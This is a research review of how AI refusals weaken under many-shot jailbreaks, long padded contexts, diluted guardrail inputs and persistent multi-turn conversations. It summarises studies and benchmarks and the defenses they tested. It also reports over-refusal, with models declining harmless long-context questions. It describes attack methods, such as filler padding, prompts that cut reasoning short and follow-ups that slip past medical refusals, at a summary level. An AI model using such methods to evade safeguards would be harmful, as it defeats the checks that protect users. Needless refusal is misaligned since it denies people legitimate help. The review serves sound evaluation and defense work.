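A developer can also change the prompt before the model reads it. Anil and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on Claude 2.0, using the deception requests with 205 harmful examples. Putting examples of refusals at the start lowered the attack success rate only from 61 to 54 percent. Placing written warnings before and after the prompt lowered it to 2 percent. The results were similar for shorter attacks. The team did not measure how much the warnings would interfere with legitimate use and left that to later work.

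Position may explain much of the difference. Chen and colleagues added one example of a refused request to prompts with 32 harmful examples. The attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B was 58 percent when the refusal came at the start of the prompt, 42.5 percent when it came in the middle, and 4.2 percent when it came after the final question.

With the refusal at the end, the rate stayed at about 4 percent or lower on four models as the number of harmful examples grew from 32 to 256. The defense stayed the same size throughout, so it appears to hold up well within this range. It also had little effect on long-document test results and raised over-refusal by less than two percentage points. But a standard over-refusal test uses short prompts. A stricter test would put a harmless question after hundreds of harmless examples, as in legitimate in-context learning. The attacks in the main comparison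 also predate the defense, and an attacker who knows about the added refusal might find a way around it.

Prompt defenses protect a service, but they don't change the model's trained behavior. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the warning or the refusal. The effects of fine-tuning stay in the model's weights, although further fine-tuning can undo them.

### More time to reason

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether longer reasoning protects o1-preview and o1-mini, two OpenAI models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Its clearest many-shot result comes from harmless math problems. The model had to solve a problem and ignore a marked block of text filled with examples of wrong answers, such as 42 every time.

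A longer block made the model copy the wrong pattern more often. At any length, though, the attack's success rate fell toward zero as the model used more computation for reasoning. The researchers had not trained the models to resist the attack. In one case with 22 examples, the model's written reasoning mentioned the pattern and the option of answering 42, but concluded that this would be wrong.

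A little reasoning sometimes made the attack more effective. When the examples gave seven times the correct answer, the attack's success rate at first rose as the model reasoned more, probably because the model needed some computation to follow the pattern. With still more reasoning, the success rate fell toward zero here too.

This result may not carry over to refusals. The mathematics prompts specified which text to ignore, whereas a model facing a harmful request has to decide whether a policy applies. On ordinary harmful requests, many-shot attacks succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, which left little room for improvement. When the researchers reworded the requests as questions about the past, attacks succeeded 25 percent of the time, and more reasoning did not clearly help. The researchers attributed this to ambiguity. For example, the automatic grader counted a general account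 of how people used to plagiarize as a failure, although they saw nothing illegal in it. These tests therefore provide little evidence about whether reasoning protects refusals.

Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. The team found a prompt that made the models reason less and combined it with 64 examples, which worked well against o1-mini but much less well against o1-preview. Yet at most settings, attacks succeeded more often in the 5 percent of cases with the most reasoning than in the typical case, perhaps because the model had got stuck in an unproductive loop.

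Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the broader claim on 12 open-source reasoning models, varying the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens. More reasoning helped the models ignore instructions planted in documents. The share that QwQ-32B ignored, for instance, rose from about 35 percent to about 75 percent. More reasoning made little difference to how often the models refused harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70 percent at every limit.

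Wu and colleagues mainly object that the reasoning itself can contain harmful text. When they scored the reasoning instead of the final answer, safety on harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 percent as the reasoning limit rose. Part of this drop occurred because there was more text to score. Harmful reasoning matters most when users can read it, as they can with open-weight models. These experiments used harmful requests without long runs of examples, so they limit the general claim about reasoning but don't contradict the many-shot result on mathematics.

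The benefit of longer reasoning may also depend on what training covered. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) studied attacks on models that process images and found that extra reasoning helped more when the attacked inputs resembled the training data. If the same is true of text, reasoning would add to the benefit of safety training on many-shot prompts but could not replace it.

### Current models

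Newer models seem to resist many-shot prompting better than Claude 2.0 did, although the attack still works better with more examples. In May 2026, Chen and colleagues published tests of models from 2024 and 2025 without added defenses. With 32 examples, the attack succeeded about 10 percent of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its success rate rose with the number of examples for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, reaching 10.7 and 12.1 percent at 256. The rate peaked much higher for the small open-weight models, at 63.5 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 39.5 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B. Size alone evidently doesn't determine how vulnerable a model is.

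Developers' reports on more recent models give less detail about the effect of adding examples to the prompt. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives violation rates of 0 to 2 percent for harmful chat requests combined with jailbreaks, but groups the jailbreaks by whether they come from the user or the system prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has one section for all jailbreaks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has separate headings for single-turn and multi-turn harmful requests, but none for many-shot prompts. A low overall violation rate is reassuring about the attacks a developer tried, but it can't show how refusals change with the number of examples unless the developer varied that number.

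*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the independent research organization FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differ more than a hundredfold between models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

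Results like these describe a whole product, which may include safeguards besides the model's own refusals. Anthropic, for example, uses separate classifiers with its Fable models to block risky exchanges. A classifier can stop a prompt with 500 harmful examples even if the model would have complied. To measure the exponent for the model alone, a tester would need to switch the classifiers off and repeat the requests with different numbers of examples.

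## Does context length alone change refusals?

A prompt with 256 harmful examples is also very long, so many-shot attacks could succeed because of what the model learns from the examples, because of the added length, or both. Researchers can separate the two effects by filling a prompt with text that gives the model no information about how to respond.

### Filler in place of examples

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* tested this on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models. The researchers chose 50 harmful questions that models refused when asked alone, then put them at the end of prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. One comparison filled the same 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples. The attack success rate depended mainly on length, rising sharply as prompts approached 128,000 tokens, however many examples they contained. If examples worked by teaching a pattern,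 2,048 of them should have been far more effective than 128.

The content of the examples also mattered little. Harmless questions with ordinary answers weakened refusals about as much as harmful ones, and more in the Llama models. Repeating a single example or using meaningless placeholder text also weakened refusals.

The in-context-learning account behind the many-shot power law does not easily explain these results. It might still explain the effect of harmless examples, since they could teach a model that the assistant always answers. But meaningless prose contains no questions or answers to learn from, so the prompt's length or strangeness must have had some effect.

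The prompts in the main experiments, however, also included an instruction to play a malicious role. There, the attack success rate first peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, then fell, then rose again near the maximum length. Safety training surely covers prompts of 1,000 tokens, so a lack of long training examples can't explain the early peak. When the researchers used a safe instruction instead, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to its maximum length. Only the late rise with the safe instruction is good evidence that length alone weakens refusals.

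Confusion can't fully explain the late rise either. A judge model counted an attack as successful only if the answer was harmful, so the models could still write harmful answers. But the study didn't measure how well they did harmless tasks at the same context length, so we can't tell whether safety fell faster than capability.

Post-training may have created some of the sensitivity to harmless text. Before instruction training, harmful examples made Llama 3.1 8B more vulnerable and harmless ones had little effect, as the in-context-learning account predicts. The instruction-tuned version resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones. This comparison covers only one small model, and the researchers call for further investigation.

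Anil and colleagues found that Claude 2.0 answered more questions when the examples covered a range of topics. In the newer study, mixing topics gave no consistent advantage. Its researchers suggest that the source of the examples may explain the difference, because theirs came from public datasets, while Anil's team generated new ones with a model that had no safety training.

### Agents with padded tasks

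Hadeliya and colleagues did measure harmless tasks at the same lengths. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark of multi-step tasks that a model carries out with simulated tools, such as a search engine or a social media account. They chose the easiest version of each task, which gives detailed instructions and names the first tool to call, so that any failures would be due to the padding rather than the task's difficulty.

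The team tried four kinds of padding: random tokens, passages of fiction, factual text related to the task's category, and descriptions of other tasks that the model should ignore. They placed the padding either before or after the task, at lengths of up to 200,000 tokens, or 800,000 for GPT-4.1-nano. With random tokens after the task, the four models changed in different ways:

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
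|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5 to 40 percent | Fell from about 80 to 40 percent |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80 percent to 10 or 40 percent | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly, then rose near the window's limit | Fell by 10 percentage points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest tested |

The paper's abstract and main text give different figures for Grok 4 Fast, which put its safety retention at 0.13 or 0.5. Its capability retention is zero, so capability fell further than safety on either figure. GPT-4.1-nano has a safety retention of 8 and a capability retention of 0.5. At 200,000 tokens, both models had become unreliable at refusing harmful requests and at completing tasks, but neither shows asymmetric extrapolation by the formal test.

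Grok 4 Fast came closest to showing weaker refusals before a severe loss of capability. Its refusals started to fall after 5,000 tokens, while its performance on harmless tasks dropped severely between 50,000 and 100,000. At some lengths in between, it was probably refusing less while still able to do much of the work. That range is more worrying than the collapse at 200,000 tokens, when the model could no longer complete harmful tasks either.

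More padding also doesn't always change refusals in the same direction. GPT-4.1-nano refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, although its competence had declined further. Testing at only one long context length could therefore be misleading about the whole range.

The type and position of the padding also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano completed more of the harmful tasks when the padding was coherent text than when it was random tokens, and did worst when the padding described other tasks. For both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, performance declined more slowly when the padding came before the task. The researchers suggest this is because the instructions are then closer to where the model starts to carry them out. The code and tool output in an agent's real context may have a different effect.

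A refusal rate also does not show when an agent refused. Some agents made one or more tool calls before refusing, and longer padding increased the share of delayed refusals, especially for Grok 4 Fast. An agent that refuses to publish a false story may already have gathered the material for it.

### Documents that bear on the request

When people supply a long context, it is usually a document related to their request rather than random tokens, and its content can affect a refusal as well as its length. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,543 test cases built around such documents, with an average length of 5,424 words. The cases cover seven kinds of safety problem and six kinds of task. Most of the 16 models tested gave safe responses less than 55 percent of the time, and doing well on short prompts did not reliably predict doing well on long ones.

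The drop in safety scores from short to long prompts looks larger than it is, because the benchmark scores long prompts more strictly. It presents each long case twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after, and counts the case as safe only if both responses are safe. If a model responded safely 80 percent of the time in each order, and the two results were independent, it would score 64 percent.

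Lu and colleagues also varied the amount of context directly. A Llama model's safety rate fell steadily as they added text. GPT-4o's rate dropped within the first 500 words and then stayed roughly level, so the presence of a relevant document apparently mattered much more for GPT-4o than the document's length. The test sorts paragraphs by relevance, so changes in content may partly explain even the Llama model's decline.

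### Plain requests in newer models

More recent models usually keep refusing a harmful request that a long prompt states openly. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In the control condition, one of 100 harmful requests appeared word for word somewhere in the context, followed by a neutral question about the material. The average share of safe responses was 100 percent with no added context, 96 percent at 16,000 tokens and 95 percent at 64,000.

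Much of that small decline comes from Gemini 3 Flash, which fell from 100 percent to 72 and then 55 percent. At 64,000 tokens, eleven of the other models were at 96 percent or higher, and the remaining three were at 91 or 92. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and both Claude models scored 100. But the requests came from AdvBench, a well-known public collection, so developers may have trained their models to refuse these or very similar requests.

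Safety was much worse when the model had to infer the harmful aim from separate pieces of information in the context. The average share of safe responses was 52 to 60 percent with no added text and 40 to 45 percent at 64,000 tokens, depending on how much reasoning the inference took. So most of the weakness was there before any text was added, and length made it somewhat worse.

The effect of length varied a lot between models. GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, responded safely to 90 to 93 percent of the inferred requests with no added context but only 37 to 44 percent at 64,000 tokens. At that length it still responded safely to 98 percent of the plainly stated requests. Qwen3-Next 80B improved from 29 to 64 percent on the hardest kind of inference. Some improvements may reflect confusion, since the scoring counts an incomplete harmful answer as safe.

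Fu and colleagues also found that models could piece together similar harmless aims with high accuracy. GPT-oss-120b can therefore probably still work out what the text asks for, even though it is less likely to refuse. More reasoning improved refusals, particularly in longer contexts, although some unsafe responses remained. The researchers' analysis of the written reasoning suggests that part of the benefit came from better recognition of harm.

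Text that a model has produced itself may have less effect. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on 50 cybersecurity tasks in which an agent analyzes a software flaw, demonstrates it and then builds a working exploit. The agent either started each phase with an empty context or kept everything from the earlier phases, which added around 330,000 tokens of processing to the demonstration phase. It carried out the same share of legitimate requests in both conditions, and its refusal rate on harmful requests was 3.9 percentage points lower when it kept the earlier context. A difference that small, on 50 tasks with one model, could easily be chance.

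### Refusing harmless questions

Long contexts can also make current models refuse more. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models a reference work about invented solar systems, guilds and creatures, then asked about facts in it. Some questions contained a false detail, such as the wrong width for a star, which the model was supposed to correct. The text always contained the correct detail, and none of the questions was harmful.

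Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none of the false-detail questions at 2,000 tokens, 70 percent at 64,000 and 90 percent at 128,000. At 64,000 tokens it still correctly answered at least 98 percent of straightforward questions about the same text, so it could find the facts but often did not use them to correct a mistake. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from 15 percent at 2,000 tokens to 79 percent at 512,000, though not steadily. Gemini 3.5 Flash never declined more than 35 percent.

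GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals of harmful tasks may partly reflect the same general reluctance. Declining to answer also distorts capability scores. When the fictional text was in one common format, Sonnet 5 said it had insufficient information in three quarters of its wrong answers to straightforward questions at 512,000 tokens. If researchers count these answers as lost competence, they understate how well the model can still find facts, which makes an asymmetry harder to detect.

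### Safety classifiers and dilution

Many services add a guardrail, a separate classifier that labels the prompt or the response safe or unsafe. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tested 13 open-weight guardrails, two of them in both strict and loose modes, for 15 sets of results. They hid a short harmful or harmless passage in Wikipedia text that some of the same guardrails had rated safe, and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words.

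Average recall, the share of harmful passages that a guardrail catches, fell from 73 to 23 percent. Recall fell for every guardrail, but the size of the drop varied widely. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, the largest, fell only from 84 to 69 percent, while ShieldGemma-9B fell from 41 percent to zero. The share of harmless passages correctly labelled safe barely changed, averaging 87 percent at the shortest length and 88 percent at the longest.

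Despite that stability, the guardrails became less accurate as passages got longer. At 32,768 words, ShieldGemma-9B labelled every passage safe, so it scored perfectly on harmless passages but caught no harmful ones. If half the passages were harmful, the average guardrail would be right about 80 percent of the time at 256 words and 55 percent at 32,768, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Some errors were formatting failures. At the longest setting, about 40 percent of WildGuard-7B's outputs couldn't be read as a verdict, and the scoring counted these as wrong.

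Chen, Wu and Hu attribute most of the loss to dilution, meaning that the harmful passage makes up a smaller share of the text as the text grows. To test this, they filled other prompts with copies of the harmful passage, which lengthened the text without diluting the harm. Average recall still fell by 18 percentage points, so length alone lowers recall, but it fell by 51 points when the filler was harmless.

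Dilution probably works through attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The weights at any position add up to 1, so every added token competes for a share. In a simplified case, suppose a harmful passage has m tokens, the filler has n, and each harmful token gets g times as much weight as a filler token. The passage's share of attention is

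mg/(mg + n)

With m = 100 and g = 20, the share is 93 percent when there are 150 filler tokens and 6 percent when there are 32,000. In the longer context, the guardrail still gives each harmful token 20 times as much weight as a filler token, but the filler has more total weight because there is so much of it.

In measurements of six guardrails, the share of attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3 to 5 between the shortest and longest settings. The guardrails' internal signal favoring the label "unsafe" also weakened. Neither change occurred in prompts filled with copies of the harmful passage.

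Two interventions further support the explanation. In texts of about 8,000 to 33,000 words, the guardrails' recall rose from 48 to 70 percent when they could attend only to the harmful passage. It fell to 24 percent when they could attend only to an equal amount of random filler, so shortening the text did not help unless the harmful passage remained. The second intervention increased attention to the harmful passage in a small set of attention heads that had proved good at finding such passages. This raised recall by up to 6.4 percentage points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

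These heads largely existed already in the general models from which developers built the guardrails, and safety training strengthened them. Detecting harm in a long text thus seems to depend partly on a general ability to find things in it. If refusals depend on the same ability, safety and capability should tend to decline together, as they did in Grok 4 Fast at 200,000 tokens.

But finding harm may be harder than finding a fact. A question about a star includes the star's name, which helps a model locate the right passage, while a guardrail has to detect harmful content that could take any form. That could explain why guardrails detect harm less reliably at context lengths where other models still retrieve facts almost perfectly. Most of these guardrails have only 4 to 12 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the larger classifiers that leading developers use.

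In prompts of about 16,000 words, recall was also 31 percentage points higher when the harmful passage came at the beginning or end than when it was in the middle. The six guardrails still missed more harmful passages with other kinds of filler, losing 41 points of recall with real chat conversations, 35 with computer code and 33 with Chinese text.

### Reading in pieces

Chen, Wu and Hu tested two remedies that require no further training. The first splits the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, so that a harmful passage makes up a large share of at least one piece. It checks each piece separately and raises an alarm if any looks unsafe. The second sharpens attention in the heads that find harmful passages, which amounts to increasing g in the simplified formula. If sharpening squares g, from 20 to 400, the passage's share of attention among 32,000 filler tokens rises from 6 to 56 percent.

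The team scored the remedies with F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. On texts it had not used to choose the settings, splitting raised the average F1 of six guardrails from 65 to 82, and sharpening raised it to 76. With splitting, F1 barely declined as texts got longer, and at 32,768 words it was 79, compared with 40 without splitting. Splitting also raised recall from 74 to 100 percent on many-shot attacks and from 65 to 81 percent on attacks that hide a harmful request in harmless text.

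Both methods increased false alarms. Across all lengths, the share of harmless texts flagged rose from 17 percent to 29 percent with splitting and to 22 percent with sharpening. Splitting adds false alarms because each piece is another chance of an error, and one error is enough to flag the whole text. Long agent runs are risky for the same reason. At 32,768 words, checking 64-word pieces flagged 75 percent of harmless texts, compared with 35 percent for 512-word pieces, so the team's system chose the piece size according to the length of the text. Splitting also nearly tripled the amount of text processed at the longest setting, while sharpening requires access to the model's internals.

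Splitting can also miss harm that is only apparent across several pieces. In Fu and colleagues' inferred requests, for example, no single part states the harmful aim, so a guardrail that checks the parts separately could approve each of them.

*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for harm that is spread out in this way. The detector first reads the whole text and condenses the evidence of risk into 16 learned vectors. A second component then reads the original text with these vectors attached and decides whether the text is unsafe. MAGE, a rival system, instead keeps written notes of limited size and updates them as it reads. It has to decide what to keep before it has seen the rest of the text, so it may discard an early clue that becomes important later.

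Hong and colleagues compared the detectors on LongSafety cases at eight lengths, from no context to more than 8,000 words. TRACE's safety rate fell from about 79 to 76 percent and MAGE's from about 78 to 55 percent. A detector trained by ordinary fine-tuning ended below 50 percent. Since TRACE and MAGE started almost level, a test on short inputs would not have revealed the difference between them. The comparison did not include lengths anywhere near 100,000 tokens. It also measured a detector's judgments, so it doesn't show that an assistant would refuse more reliably.

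Condensing a prompt can itself weaken refusals if the model no longer sees the original. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) tested encoders that save computation by turning a prompt into a shorter internal representation. With one encoder, a Mistral model's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 63 to 11 percent. With a different encoder, another Mistral model's rate fell from 21 to 9 percent. Neither model refused harmless prompts more often. TRACE also uses a condensed version, but its second component still reads the full text.

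## Do refusals last over many turns?

ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long conversations, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). OpenAI wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI gave no failure rates and did not say how long a conversation must be before the problem appears.

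OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes new training meant to help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges gradually. It reports that in tests with long conversations, safe responses improved by 50 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16 percent in cases of harm to others.

OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after, the number of turns, or whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. A relative gain of 50 percent could mean a rise from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90. Because no rate can exceed 100 percent, the earlier version responded safely in at most 67 percent of the self-harm tests if the gain is relative, and in at most 50 percent if it is in percentage points. OpenAI designed these tests around difficult cases, so the rates in everyday use were presumably higher.

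Risk can also build up across separate conversations, as when someone hints at a plan in one chat and asks an ordinary-looking question in the next. OpenAI now has a model write short, temporary notes about serious warning signs, which ChatGPT can consult later. In tests across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses improved by 52 percent for harm to others and 39 percent for suicide and self-harm, though OpenAI again gave no baselines. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes.

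A long conversation affects refusals differently than a long document does, because the user can try again after a refusal and the model's own earlier replies are part of the input for each new one.

### Competence over several turns

Models also get worse at ordinary tasks when a conversation has several turns. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece per turn. Across six kinds of task, models scored 39 percent lower on average than when they received the whole instruction at once, a capability retention of 0.61. Most of the loss disappeared when all the pieces came in a single message, so the models could understand the pieces well enough.

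The models often guessed at missing details, proposed a full solution too early, and then relied on it even when later messages contradicted it. Their best attempts were nearly as good as before, but their results varied much more between attempts.

A model that loses track of a requirement from an earlier message might also lose track of a warning sign, so a decline in refusals over several turns could be part of a general weakness. The models in this experiment date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may lose less, so 0.61 is only a rough point of comparison for the safety results below.

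### A persistent user

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tracked refusals over many more turns than most tests do. They gave three open-weight models two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and one for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the original aim without encodings, invented personas or other jailbreak techniques. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labeled every reply safe or unsafe.

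The study counts each message separately, so its greatest depth, 101, is the model's 51st reply. Up to the sixth reply, the researchers explored every branch of a tree in which each message received two alternative responses. Such a tree soon becomes too large to compute, so for the longer test they sampled 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request. The share of safe replies fell in all six cases:

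| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Safety retention ranged from 0.18 to 0.44 at the 51st reply, but between two thirds and three quarters of the total loss had occurred by the sixth. All three models also yielded more on the medical request, perhaps because the line between helpful and harmful advice is less clear there.

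These rates are for a given reply, not cumulative over a conversation. But they include conversations in which the model has already given an unsafe answer, and one unsafe answer may make another more likely. If so, the overall rate can drop considerably even if the model never becomes more likely to abandon a refusal.

A simple calculation shows how. Let f be the chance that an unsafe reply follows a safe one, and r the chance that a safe reply follows an unsafe one. If s is the share of safe replies at one point, the share at the next is

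s(1 − f) + (1 − s)r

The share of safe replies settles at r/(f + r). If every conversation starts with a safe reply, the chance of giving way (f) is always 15 percent and the chance of recovering (r) is always 5 percent, then the share is about 50 percent at the sixth reply, 26 percent at the 20th and 25 percent at the 51st. These invented numbers come close to some of the measured ones, even though the chance of giving way is the same at every step, because conversations in this example go wrong early and rarely recover.

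Salmani and Lewis describe one conversation test in which safety fell further near the end. With constant failure rates, the curve should have been almost flat by then. They don't report the rate of first failures at each turn, which would settle the matter.

### When the user's messages become safer

A persistent user might get better at asking. To check this, Salmani and Lewis ran the same classifier on the simulated user's messages. Many of the early messages were unsafe, but from a depth of about 30 to 40 onward, the classifier rated roughly half or more of them safe. It rated the model's replies safe less often, and their safety kept declining. If a reply depended only on the message just before it, safer messages should have brought safer replies.

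The researchers therefore suspect that the conversation's history matters. Earlier requests and the model's own concessions stay in its context, and a model that has given part of an answer may go on to give the rest. Laban and colleagues saw something similar in harmless tasks, where models relied too much on their own early attempts.

A message that looks safer may be just as effective, though. Once a model has begun to comply, a polite request for more detail may be enough, and a classifier may not flag it. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge this and don't attribute the decline to the number of turns alone, because the user's messages and the model's replies accumulate at the same time. Replacing the model's earlier concessions with refusals and then continuing the conversation would help separate these causes.

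The judge's labels may also be wrong. No human reviewer checked them, and a hostile conversation history might lead the judge to flag harmless replies. It could instead miss harmful ones, since many guardrails miss more harm as the text gets longer.

The experiment covers only two requests and fairly small models. It also doesn't measure competence, so it can't establish that safety behaviors and capabilities extrapolate differently. By its 51st reply, a model with three billion parameters may be a poor assistant on any subject. The results do show that a model can refuse 100 percent of the time on the first message and still fail often a few messages later.

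### Three fixed messages

*TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) uses 500 scripted medical conversations of three turns each. Every model received the same messages regardless of its replies, so the user could not adapt to them. In the first message, the user describes a serious condition, such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, announces a plan to treat it without a doctor, and asks for medication. The next two messages pursue the same aim in other words, for example by asking what doctors usually prescribe.

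The researchers counted a reply as unsafe if it made the plan easier to carry out, for instance by recommending a drug or giving a dose, even if it also urged the user to see a doctor. An intermediate label covered relevant information that stopped short of this. They defined collapse as a safe first reply followed by at least one unsafe reply. The results for eight models were:

| Model | Unsafe, turn 1 | Unsafe, turn 2 | Unsafe, turn 3 | Collapse after a safe first reply |
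|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 25.8% | 12.0% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 40.4% | 21.4% | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 52.0% | 34.6% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8% | 72.2% | 59.6% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.8% | 73.4% | 71.0% | 81.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0% | 83.4% | 83.4% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 91.2% | 86.4% | 96.2% |
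| All models | 26.4% | 63.0% | 53.1% | 61.4% |

Most of the failures came at the first follow-up. Of the 2,915 conversations that began safely, 1,565 (54 percent) became unsafe at the second turn. Of the remaining 1,350, 224 (17 percent) became unsafe at the third. The conversations that stayed safe through the second turn probably involved more cautious models or easier cases, so the lower rate doesn't mean that the models grew more careful. But if each additional turn steadily weakened refusals, we would expect the rate to rise.

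Some models also recovered. Of the 2,521 replies that were unsafe at the second turn, 495 were followed by a safe reply at the third. Grok 4.3 was slightly safer at the third turn than at the first, while Llama 4 Maverick did not improve between the second and third. Recovery helps with whatever the user asks next, but the user still knows any dose the model has already given.

A model's first reply only partly predicts its later behavior. Ranking the models by first-turn safety gave broadly the same order as ranking them by collapse, with four of 28 pairs reversed. But first-turn safety was a poorer guide to the size of the differences. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were only six percentage points apart at the first turn, yet Gemini collapsed about twice as often.

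### What the follow-up asks

The rate of unsafe replies varied with the wording of the follow-up. After a safe first reply, 80 percent of replies were unsafe when the user asked what other people in this situation take, and 76 percent when the question sounded educational. When the user asked about getting the medicine from a pharmacy, only 22 percent were unsafe. All of these are second turns, so the number of turns can't explain the difference. But Jamil and Schmitt did not assign the types of follow-up at random, so other features of the cases may account for some of it.

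Many of the follow-ups would be reasonable questions in a fresh conversation. They are risky here because the user has just announced a dangerous plan, and the model has to connect the two messages. Models also struggle to recognize harm when they must infer it from separate passages of a long context. But in TAF-MED the important fact is only one or two messages back, so distance can hardly explain the failures.

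There is better evidence of the judge's accuracy for the medical results than for those of Salmani and Lewis. GPT-4o labeled all the replies, and two physicians independently checked 400 conversations, then settled their disagreements. GPT-4o agreed with them on 94 percent of replies. It was slightly too lenient, finding a collapse rate of 55 percent in that sample, compared with the physicians' 60 percent.

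The benchmark does not test over-refusal. Every user in it declares a plan to self-treat, so a model that refused all questions about medication would get a perfect score. Jamil and Schmitt also turned off extended reasoning where they could and used no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions at the start of a conversation), so a finished product may behave differently.

Competence over the same three turns is also unknown. If every reply that was not unsafe counts as a success, safety retention was 0.50 at the second turn and 0.64 at the third, close to the 0.61 that Laban and colleagues found for ordinary tasks. The models and tasks differ too much for a proper comparison, but a loss of this size does not by itself suggest that refusals are more fragile than competence.

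Leading models did much better on another three-turn medical test, *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 22 models questions in Japanese that violate medical ethics and rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 10. The median fell from 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed above 9 throughout, and GPT-5 stayed between 8 and 9.

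These conversations typically start with an innocent question and become openly harmful, so much of the overall decline comes from the requests getting harder. But the harm is also easier to recognize by the last turn. That may be why models from leading developers did so well on this test, while later models from some of the same developers often failed when the follow-up sounded like an ordinary health question. The two tests use different scales, so this explanation is tentative.

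Liu and colleagues also compared two Qwen3 models with versions that another developer had fine-tuned for medicine. The medical versions scored lower on safety, by 1.1 points at 8 billion parameters and 1.55 points at 32 billion. The medical fine-tuning had apparently weakened the safety behavior the models learned earlier.

### Conversations with real users

All these tests used simulated or scripted users. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead used messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT. Its benchmark measures social behavior rather than refusals. It checks, for example, whether a model flatters the user, claims to have feelings, or presents itself as a replacement for human company.

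The multi-turn test used 229 conversations of two to five turns, chosen because ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable but a later one was not. For each user message, 16 newer models saw the real conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply. Each conversation had its own checks, 728 in all, and a model failed a check if any of its replies in that conversation broke the check's rule.

Models failed more often in longer conversations than on opening messages. Grok 4.7, the best model in both settings, failed 13.8 percent of checks on opening messages and 20.1 percent in the longer conversations. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 19.2 and 24.0 percent. Each of the 15 models that took both tests broke at least one rule in a larger share of conversations than of single queries.

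The extra replies could account for this increase, since each conversation gave a model at least two chances to fail a check. If Grok 4.7 failed 13.8 percent of the time on each of two independent replies, it would fail at least once in 25.7 percent of cases, more than the 20.1 percent observed. The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra gives 34.7 percent, compared with 24.0 percent observed. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, and the two tests use different queries. Even so, the results don't clearly show that a model's later replies are worse than its earlier ones.

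The researchers chose conversations in which ChatGPT had gone wrong after the first turn, so the later messages may be unusually difficult. The newer models also received ChatGPT's earlier replies, including any bad ones, instead of their own, and may have continued in the same style. This keeps the test identical for every model, but it can't show how a model would respond after its own earlier replies.

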